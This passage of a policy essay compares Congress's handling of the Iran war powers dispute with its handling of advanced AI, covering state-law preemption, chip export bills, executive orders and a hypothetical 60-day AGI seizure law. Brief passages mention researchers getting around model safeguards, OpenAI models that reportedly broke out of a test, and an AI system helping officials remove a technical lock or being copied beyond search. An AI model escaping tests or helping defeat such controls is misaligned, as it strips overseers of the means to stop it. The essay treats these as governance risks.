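| Congress never authorized the war | Expected it, since Trump did not ask | Expected it | Expected Trump's majority to support him if he asked |
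| The parties tried to trade war limits for munitions money | Expected opponents to refuse the money outright | Expected Congress to pay and disclaim the war | Expected a trade |

The structural view did best overall. Party explains nearly every vote, and only the structural view predicted the trade now under discussion. It explains less well which Republicans broke with Trump and when, since it gives no reason to expect Murkowski to change her vote because a deadline had passed.

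The evasion view explains the most important moment, 1 May, when the law required Trump to stop and he kept going, relying on an argument that fails under the executive branch's own definition. Everything opponents did afterward was an attempt to end the war by a vote, although the legal deadline was supposed to end it without one. But the evasion view also implies that Congress would stop such a war if it could, which is doubtful in the Senate's case. Opponents never had more than 50 votes there, so they could not have passed a binding resolution with all senators voting, even if the president had no veto.

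The abdication view was partly right. It predicted that members would stay silent, but they could not, mainly because the Senate's fast track lets one senator force a vote. Kaine and his allies used it almost every week. The 50 senators who opposed the war took a clear position, as did most of those who supported Trump. But in January senators used a procedural argument to avoid a direct vote, and in June Cassidy gave up his vote in exchange for a briefing.

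The lack of an authorization is limited evidence for abdication, because loyalty to Trump could have produced it as easily as fear of blame, and the votes do not reveal which motive was at work. Republicans controlled both chambers, and the War Powers Resolution gives a timely authorization bill its own fast track. Many Republicans who repeatedly voted to let the war continue could have voted to approve it, which would have made the argument over the clock irrelevant. If they were reluctant to take responsibility for the war, they behaved as Ely would have expected. But Trump neither asked for an authorization nor accepted that he needed one, so a Republican who proposed one would have been implying that the president was fighting illegally.

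## How Congress has handled advanced AI so far

Fisher studied Congress's habits in budgeting as well as war, and advanced AI is a more recent case. Members of Congress have introduced many bills on it, but their clearest vote removed a provision from a bill, and in 2026 most new federal policy on the strongest AI models came from the president.

### Ninety-nine to one

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and local governments from regulating AI for ten years. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record as *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), Senator Jeff Merkley complained that the ban was "buried nearly 300 pages into this bill". Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote on X that she had not known about the provision and would have voted no if she had. The bill passed by 215 votes to 214, so a no vote from her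 would have defeated it.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban so that states regulating AI risked losing federal broadband grants. The Texas Tribune (2025) named Republicans Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among the strongest opponents. These four and all 47 senators on the Democratic side would have had 51 votes to remove the ban.

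Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a weaker, five-year version of the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which Cruz said Trump supported, but Blackburn then withdrew her support. She argued that it could still let technology companies exploit children and artists, and that Congress should pass its own protections before blocking state ones (Hendrix 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

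Cruz had given up by the early hours of 1 July. He acknowledged that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter" (*Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*). He suggested a voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one, according to Axios (2025). The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it. The Senate Press Gallery's floor log (2025) puts the result at 4:24 a.m.

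Cruz's remark resembles the argument in Ely's book, but he was guessing at other senators' motives and had his own reasons to want his defeat to go unrecorded. The vote total also overstates how much senators agreed. Once Cruz had given up, senators who liked the ban gained nothing by voting for it, and joining a nearly unanimous vote was very safe. Senators were probably much more evenly divided a few days earlier.

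Party loyalty does not explain the 99-1 vote. Minutes later, senators split 47 to 53 along party lines on an amendment about wind and solar power. Two White House technology advisers supported the ban, and it was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). But PBS reported that most Republican governors had written to Congress opposing it, so Republican senators had allies on both sides.

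The vote left states free to regulate AI but did not create a national rule. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, said removing the ban would give the Senate time to write one.

### Overriding the states without Congress

Republican leaders in the House tried again in late 2025, this time through the annual defense bill, and failed. Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order in December that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened in the order to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

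An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Trump could not impose the ban that the Senate had rejected. He could only make it more expensive for states to regulate. As in the war powers cases, Congress would have to pass a law, probably over a veto, to make him stop. But a state that loses money or faces a lawsuit can defend itself in court much more easily than a member of Congress can sue over a war.

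A bipartisan House proposal from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years and write some existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The disagreement seems to be partly about terms, such as how long states must wait and what protection the federal government offers in the meantime.

### Chips in the defense bill

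Congress has been more willing to act on exports of the chips used to train and run AI models. In 2025 supporters of tighter controls tried to attach the GAIN AI Act to the defense bill. It would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, lobbied against it with White House backing, and negotiators removed it from the bill, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

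Supporters returned in July 2026 with three measures for the next defense bill, and the Chinese government denounced them (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September, Senate Democrats pressed Trump on export controls as he met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping (Roll Call, 2026, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*). A president can relax his own rules in a deal with another country, but not a ban that Congress has written into law.

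On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval congressional leaders needed to include them in the defense bill. The Washington Sun reported the same day that lawmakers were still seeking Trump's approval. As of 5 December neither chamber had held a final vote on the bill.

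The three bills cover different parts of the supply chain:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' use of such chips over the internet, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
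- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and give allied countries 150 days to adopt similar controls.

Like the 60-day clock, the 18-month ban holds without another vote by Congress once it is law. The 30-day window for other licenses has the opposite default, because a sale goes ahead if Congress does nothing. Since *Chadha*, Congress can block a sale only by passing legislation that the president can veto. Congress has had a similar window for large arms sales since the 1970s, and through 2025 it had never blocked a sale with a joint resolution. It passed three such resolutions in 2019, mostly about sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

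The method also fits the structural view's account of bargaining, since Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. If the chip ban passes, it would go further than the refueling ban that opponents of the Yemen war won the same way, because it would take away a choice the president now has.

Defense bills also attract proposals that might struggle to get a vote of their own. Some senators sought to add an antitrust exemption for AI to one such bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The exemption could matter for safety, because rival companies that agree to slow down or share precautions risk breaking antitrust law.

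### What the president did with existing powers

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary arrangement for developers of the most advanced models to work with federal agencies on national security assessments. The order explicitly ruled out requiring developers to get a license before releasing a model (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*).

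The same month, the Commerce Department took a much firmer step. After researchers found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the department sent the company a letter requiring it to get licenses to export them. Mills describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The department can impose such a requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a general rule.

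The department used a general rule to restrict remote access. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centers outside China, which let them use chips they could not import. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The department issued it as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before considering public comments. Congress was still negotiating its own language on the same problem.

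Congress gave the executive branch broad power over exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Commerce Department was using that power, so none of this is evasion in the sense that the 1 May letter on Iran was. In Fisher's terms, Congress delegated its power rather than abdicating it. But Congress has not set a comparable policy on which models American companies may build or release at home.

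The White House filled part of that gap with voluntary measures. On 29 September it issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), alongside an agreement with AI companies. Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The order also directed the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

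Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump's social media announcement did not explain what powers the group would have or who would oversee it, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted.

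A president can make officials who already report to him work together without a new law, but he would need one to give them powers that no existing law provides or money that Congress has not approved for the purpose. The announcement was therefore probably lawful, but it shows little about what the group can do.

As far as the announcement shows, Congress learned about the group much as the public did. Trump said the group would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026). Congress is not on that list. The War Powers Resolution requires a report to Congress within 48 hours, but no similar law covers a presidential task force on AI. Committees can still call Clayton to testify about the group's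 work.

### Bills on extreme risk

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further than voluntary testing. It would create a program in the Energy Department to test the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, for dangers such as loss of human control. A company that released such a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

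The bill would require much less of Congress than of companies. The energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days, and the department would have to develop options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, including possible nationalization. But Congress would not have to vote on the plan or the options. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so inaction would remove the safeguard, whereas under the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock, inaction is meant to end the president's use of force.

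The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and had not reached the Senate floor by the end of 2025. The American AI Security Act, which Mills also describes, would make some requirements mandatory. Its sponsors introduced it on 18 September 2026, less than seven weeks before the midterm elections, which left little time for a vote that year.

Congress did pass a more modest measure in the defense law for 2026, directing the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, and report back. This may be a sensible first step for legislators who do not yet know what they want, but it puts off a decision.

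### Why there have been so few decisions

Lobbying is the easiest explanation to check, because companies took public positions on three measures that Congress settled or nearly settled.

| Measure | Companies' position | White House position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | Microsoft and Meta wanted it | For | Senate removed it |
| GAIN AI Act, late 2025 | Nvidia opposed it | Against | Negotiators removed it |
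| Three chip bills, 2026 | Nvidia and AMD wanted them removed or softened | Trump's approval still pending | Leaders agreed to include them |

The companies won once, lost once and were close to losing again in December 2026. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) describes their lobbying of the administration that September. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act, which would now let companies service restricted machines in China with U.S. permission, so lobbying may change a bill's details even when it cannot stop the bill. It is harder to say what defeated the GAIN AI Act, because Nvidia and the White House both opposed it.

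Party loyalty explains less about how Congress has handled AI than about how it has handled Iran. Republicans defied White House advisers over state AI laws, and the chip bills have support from both Jim Banks, a conservative Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a liberal Democrat. But party leaders decide which bills reach the floor, and a chairman can hold one back to spare the president an awkward vote. Roll calls don't show those decisions, so party loyalty could still matter a good deal for bills that never got a vote.

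Some of the disagreement is sincere. Blackburn wanted states to protect children until Congress did, while supporters of a ban on state AI laws worried that different rules in every state would slow American companies. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican representative, argues that the defense bill should protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. Members with such views may block a bill out of conviction rather than fear.

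Lack of expertise is another plausible explanation. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported that Blackburn told her colleagues the Senate had shown it could not legislate on emerging technology. Greene's vote for a provision she had not noticed was more a failure of attention than of expertise, but members with better technical staff might have caught it. The chip bills suggest that Congress can master difficult technical material when it builds on existing laws and committees. It has much less to build on for deciding how to test a model for loss of control.

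Blame avoidance is the hardest of these explanations to test. Members may be avoiding the Hawley-Blumenthal bill because they fear the consequences of a vote, but the outcome would look the same if they disagreed with it, did not understand it or had not got around to it. Cruz's remark and the preference for studies and voluntary programs support the explanation. But 99 senators went on record once Blackburn insisted, much as Kaine's use of the fast track put senators on record over Iran.

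The next Congress may help show whether party loyalty explains the delay better than the other causes do. Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and Democrats will then control both chambers. If sponsors reintroduce the bills on extreme risk and Democratic leaders also fail to bring them to a vote, Republican loyalty to Trump will be a less convincing explanation.

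## What each view predicts for urgent AGI decisions

No president has yet taken control of a company's most advanced AI system under a law with a deadline. Any forecast of what Congress would do must therefore be inferred from decisions about war, which differ from decisions about AI in ways that sometimes change the forecast. The comparison is still useful because some proposals for AI already copy the War Powers Resolution.

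### Proposals that borrow from war powers

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, has drawn the comparison most directly. *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks 2023) starts from the War Powers Resolution and the covert action statute. The covert action statute requires a president to approve each secret operation in writing and tell congressional leaders and the intelligence committees, generally beforehand. Deeks proposes that the president sign an "AI Determination" before an agency uses a high-risk tool, such as one that could start an armed conflict on its own. The president would have to find that the tool was necessary and lawful and that its benefits outweighed its risks, and notify certain committees soon afterward.

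Deeks's 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*, also proposes a joint committee of Congress on AI. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, likes the plan but points out that notification laws assume a distinct event to report, such as a missile strike, whereas an AI system that helps run a battlefield may never be switched off. Patel also asks whether members and their staff could evaluate what they were told. Deeks concedes that Congress may have little interest in oversight, since both parties see AI as the key to competing with China.

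Deeks writes about tools that agencies use, while *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a larger "US National Project" in which the government takes increasingly direct control of domestic AI development, perhaps by backing one developer. For such a project, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject major steps, such as training a new model or giving a system wider permissions. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* calls for writing a template now, with expiry dates, outside audits and oversight that works despite classification. A government would probably design such a project in a crisis, when it is likely to use whatever plan already exists.

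### Eighteen days in June

The closest real case is the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 restricting access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, but did not take control of the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

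Members of Congress reacted quickly, but only with questions. Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent the department twelve questions, asking about the legal basis, the evidence, and who could restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). In August, five Democratic senators were still asking what legal authorities the administration would rely on for such restrictions (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

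The case gives the evasion view some support. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) found the legal authority plausible, but a Harvard Law Review blog essay argues that the department had to stretch the words "export" and "release" to cover people who merely might use a model. The case is less useful for judging the abdication view, because Congress hardly had time to legislate in 18 days.

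The order's effects also outlasted it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future model releases, according to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*. A 60-day limit would have made no difference, because the department got what it wanted by day 18.

### A seizure under a 60-day law

Suppose Congress has passed a law letting the president take control of a private AGI system in an emergency. He must notify Congress within 48 hours of deploying it, and his authority ends 60 days later unless Congress passes a law approving the project. A leading developer then builds a system that can do most research as well as the developer's own staff can. The president declares an emergency, takes control of the system and runs it in a classified project to stay ahead of China.

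The law is imaginary, but a larger government role in AI companies is plausible. Trump told reporters in June 2026 that a partnership between the public and the companies would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

| Step | Evasion view | Abdication view | Structural view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Congress told? | A few leaders get a late, vague notice | Leaders get a notice and do not ask for more | The president's opponents demand details and his allies do not |
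| Does the clock start? | His lawyers say it has not | Members leave the question to his lawyers | Members divide by party over whether it has |
| Do leaders schedule a vote? | Yes, if they know enough to object | They delay, or propose a study | Yes, if his opponents control the chamber |
| Is the vote binding? | He finds a reason why it does not apply | Members prefer a vote with no legal effect | Approval needs a majority, but an order to stop needs two-thirds |
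| Is money withheld? | He uses money he already has | Congress pays and disclaims the project | Congress trades money for limits |

Secrecy makes the first step favor the president much more than it usually does in war. The public learned of the June order because Anthropic announced it, but the government could forbid the developer in a classified project to announce such an order. If the president told only a handful of congressional leaders, they could not tell their colleagues, and the rest of Congress would have nothing to vote on. Ely did not blame Congress for the secret bombing of Cambodia, and his reasoning would also excuse members who knew nothing of an AI project.

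A seizure would be hard to hide so completely, though. The developer's next product would not appear, and hundreds of engineers would know why. That is closer to the secret war in Laos, which members of Congress could have investigated if they had wanted to. Secrecy would still do damage because fewer people would check the president's reasoning. In a book excerpt that the Miller Center published, Deeks uses the Gulf of Tonkin incident as an example of how this leads to worse decisions.

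The second step depends on what "AGI" and "deploying" mean. Lawyers could argue that the system is not AGI because it still fails at some things most people can do, or that running it inside a government laboratory is testing, not deployment. They could also treat each updated version as a new system with its own 60 days, much as earlier administrations split one conflict into many. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) warns that some of the most serious risks may come from models companies use internally. A narrow reading of "deploying" would exclude those models.

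Small differences in wording would matter a great deal. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban "artificial superintelligence". Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The Associated Press described it as AI that exceeds human ability (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A system exactly as good as a human expert would be illegal under the first wording but legal under the second.

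A president would want a broad definition when claiming the power and a narrow one when the deadline approached. The Trump administration did something similar with the boat strikes, which it called part of an armed conflict but not hostilities. A president could also claim to be using a different law. Grabow (2026) writes in *The Defense Production Act* that the act, written to mobilize industry for war, now supports subsidies for favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". A president could also claim a power that needs no statute. The Supreme Court rejected such a claim when Truman seized the steel mills, but The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argues that a president has inherent emergency power to impose oversight on AI companies, short of nationalizing them.

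The government's voluntary review of new models already has a poorly defined time limit. Under Executive Order 14409, developers give the government access for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that nobody outside the process knows when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension or what happens when they run out.

The third step best separates the abdication and structural views. From January 2027 Democrats will control the schedule in both chambers while a Republican is president. The structural view predicts that they would bring an AGI seizure to a vote because doing so would embarrass an opponent. Ely's abdication argument predicts that they would hold hearings and let day 60 pass without a vote.

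At the fourth step, the president needs Congress's approval only if he accepts that the time limit has started. A majority in either chamber can then end the project by refusing to approve it. Otherwise, Congress has to order him to stop, and he can veto the order. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 has the same weakness. Niskanen Center's *There’s Bipartisan Consensus on Reforming the National Emergency System* explains that any member could originally force a vote on a concurrent resolution to end an emergency. After *Chadha*, ending one took a joint resolution. Turberville and Williams, in *The Sweeping Presidential Powers Allowed by National Emergencies*, count only one emergency that Congress has ended.

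Control of funding would give Congress little influence during the first 60 days. In this scenario, the developer has already paid the high cost of training the advanced model and owns the chips to run it. The president could probably cover two months of operation from existing defense funds, or the developer might pay for it as a partner. A longer project would need new data centers and more staff, and Congress could then bargain over the annual defense bill. Congress has likewise had much more success using funding to influence long wars than short ones.

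### No casualty lists, few independent experts, and no way back

In 2006 Republicans lost more votes where more local soldiers had died. A classified AI project would produce no casualties unless something went badly wrong, so members of Congress would have less to fear from voters if they let it continue. Job losses might make voters care instead, because people notice a layoff more easily than a risk, and Sanders talks about jobs at least as much as about extinction. But a secret research project would not obviously put anyone out of work within 60 days.

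Legislators would also depend on experts who had a stake in the answer. A member who doubted the president's account of Kosovo could watch the bombing on television, but someone has to test an AI system to learn whether it is safe. Most people who can run such tests work for the government or for AI companies. Even the administration relied on a company in June. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the Anthropic order to a phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. De Mooy notes that the administration has reportedly told its own testing center to stop publishing its assessments, which leaves Congress with less information.

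The most important difference between a war and an AGI project may be that the AGI project could do permanent damage before a 60-day limit expires. Wars also do permanent damage, but a president can usually stop the bombing before most of what Congress wanted to prevent has happened. An AGI project could copy the system to places nobody can fully search, use it to design a stronger successor, or frighten China into a dangerous response. Ending the president's authority would not reverse any of these.

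Suppose the project has a 50% chance (an invented figure) of taking such a step in any 20-day period. The chance that it has not yet taken one is one half on day 20 and one in eight on day 60. The reform bills that would shorten the war powers clock to 20 days would help, but Congress would still be too late half the time. A rule that requires approval before the dangerous step, like the one in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, avoids this problem.

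This weakens the evasion view's usual remedy more than its diagnosis, because a president who could finish everything that mattered in 40 days would not need to evade a 60-day limit.

### A legislator with two things to fear

In the earlier model, a legislator could safely vote against a war that looked hopeless. Legislators may have no safe vote on an AGI project, because they can fear blame both for permitting a disaster and for losing a race with China. The senators expressed both fears in their August letter, saying that the government could not be passive after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and warning that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models.

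Let *q* be the chance of a disaster if the project continues and *s* the chance that China gets ahead if it stops. A vote that proves right earns 2 points. A legislator who approved a project that ends in disaster loses 18, and one who stopped it and saw China get ahead loses 8. These numbers are again invented. If silence scores zero, the average payoffs are:

- voting to approve: 2(1 − *q*) − 18*q*, which is positive only if *q* is below 10%
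- voting to stop: 2(1 − *s*) − 8*s*, which is positive only if *s* is below 20%

Silence is therefore best whenever *q* is above 10% and *s* is above 20%, however large either becomes. In the war model, silence was best only for a middle range of doubt.

Voters might also blame members who did nothing. Suppose a silent member takes a quarter of the blame for whatever follows. If the clock is running, silence stops the project, so the member risks a quarter of the blame for China getting ahead. If the president's lawyers have stopped the clock, silence lets the project continue, and the member risks a quarter of the blame for a disaster. With *s* at 60%, the payoffs are:

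| | *q* = 15% | *q* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Vote to approve | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| Vote to stop | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| Silence, clock running | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Silence, clock stopped | −0.68 | −1.35 |

If the chance of disaster is 15%, this legislator votes to approve the project when the deadline clock is running and stays silent when it is not. The project continues in both cases, so a working deadline would make Congress take responsibility without making the decision more cautious. At 30%, the legislator does best by staying silent in either case, and the project ends only if the clock is running. The dispute over what counts as "deploying" could therefore matter more than any speech or vote, because it affects whether the clock runs.

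The model probably overstates how much a legislator gains by voting to stop the project. If Congress ended the project and nothing bad happened, nobody could show that a disaster had been avoided, so the legislator might never get the 2 points. The model also covers only disasters that voters survive. Legislators have other reasons to fear human extinction, but no voters would be left to punish them for it.

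### Why Congress might act this time

The best historical reason for optimism is the atomic bomb, because secrecy and difficult physics evidently did not stop Congress from taking charge of atomic policy. In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which put atomic energy under civilian rather than military control. It also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both chambers and both parties. Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004) describes how the committee met in closed session and wrote the bills that shaped atomic policy into the Cold War.

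Members of Congress would also have a personal reason to act that they usually lack in war, because a president who alone controlled AGI might need Congress much less. Forethought warns that AI could replace the officials and soldiers who now refuse or delay unlawful orders. Even loyal members of the president's party would have a reason to want limits, since they would have to consider what the next president might do with the same system.

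There are already signs of interest. Both Republicans and Democrats signed the House letter in June. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency sets rules. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when Democrats will control both chambers.

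This case has some merit but is not strong. The Sanders bill has not moved since it went to a committee in September, and the Associated Press reported that lawmakers had struggled to agree even on milder rules. The atomic precedent is also an imperfect fit, because Congress wrote those laws after the war, when Germany and Japan had surrendered and no other country had the bomb. During the war, the Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion while most members of Congress did not know what the money was for. The precedent suggests that Congress can write good rules for a dangerous technology in calmer times, but not that it would confront a president during a race.

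The evasion view would look wrong if a president gave full notice, accepted that the time limit was running and asked for a vote, and Congress still avoided deciding. The abdication view would look wrong if members of Congress demanded a vote without being asked, early on while the outcome was uncertain, and then enforced the result by withholding money. A letter or a nonbinding resolution would not be enough, because members can use either and still escape responsibility.

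The structural view would be hard to defend if Democrats who controlled both chambers and knew the facts approved a Republican president's project without getting anything in return, even though they could end it simply by withholding approval. It would also look wrong if many members of the president's own party voted to override his veto. But Democrats might approve the project because they feared China rather than blame, so the debate and the terms of the approval would matter as well as the vote.

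### Matching the safeguard to the problem

A safeguard that would restrain an evasive president may do nothing about a Congress that does not want to decide.

| Safeguard | Against an evasive president | Against a reluctant Congress |
|---|---|---|
| The order that seizes the system also starts the clock | Yes | No |
| Published tests for which systems the law covers | Partly | No |
| A fast track that lets one member force a vote | No | Yes |
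| A joint committee with its own experts | Partly, by checking his claims | Only if the problem is ignorance |
| Authority that ends unless Congress approves | Only if he accepts that the law applies | Yes |
| Independent board approval before each major step | Yes, if he cannot fire the board | Yes |
| Access to the system that expires automatically | Yes, until someone removes the lock | Yes |

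The first safeguard is easy to adopt and would fix the worst flaw in the imaginary law. If the president's signature on the seizure order started the 60 days, his lawyers could not argue that a system dangerous enough to seize was not advanced enough for the law to cover. Published tests are harder to get right. Many proposals cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which is easy to measure. But De Mooy points out that later training can make a model more capable without pushing it over that threshold. She would use the threshold as a first screen and add tests for dangerous abilities.

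Neither would make Congress vote. A fast-track procedure would, as it did in the Senate over Iran, but forcing a vote does not override a veto. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a 2019 bill, tried to solve that problem by ending any national emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Aftergood, 2019, *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"*). Reluctant members could then stop a president by doing nothing. But the War Powers Resolution has the same default, and presidents have avoided it by denying that it applied.

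The 9/11 Commission wanted to revive the atomic energy committee as a model for overseeing intelligence because that model would have put expertise and control of spending in one committee. Deeks's joint committee on AI could work similarly. It would help members who do not understand the technology or cannot get the facts, but members who understand it and fear the vote would have another committee to leave the problem to.

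The last two safeguards in the table work against both evasion and abdication because they do not depend on either branch behaving well. A board that must approve each new training run acts before the damage is done and does not need another vote in Congress. But if the president can fire its members, he can replace them when he dislikes a decision. A technical lock is harder to get around by legal argument. The system could stop running on day 60 unless a court or board outside the executive branch renewed its access, much as Ely wanted judges to act as Ulysses' crew. Officials with a full copy of the system might be able to remove the lock, perhaps with the system's help, and a lock that worked could shut the system off during a real emergency.

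Federal policy is moving away from giving outsiders this kind of control. A June 2026 national security memorandum, quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which U.S. forces depend. This is sensible, because a supplier should not be able to switch off the military's tools during a war. The directive would rule out giving this control to the developer, though perhaps not to a court or a board.

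All of these safeguards need a law, so the president would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto. Forethought suggests attaching rules for government AI to the annual defense and intelligence bills, which are harder for him to veto. Congress would have the best chance of doing this before a seizure, when members could vote on a general rule without having to choose between a particular project and China.
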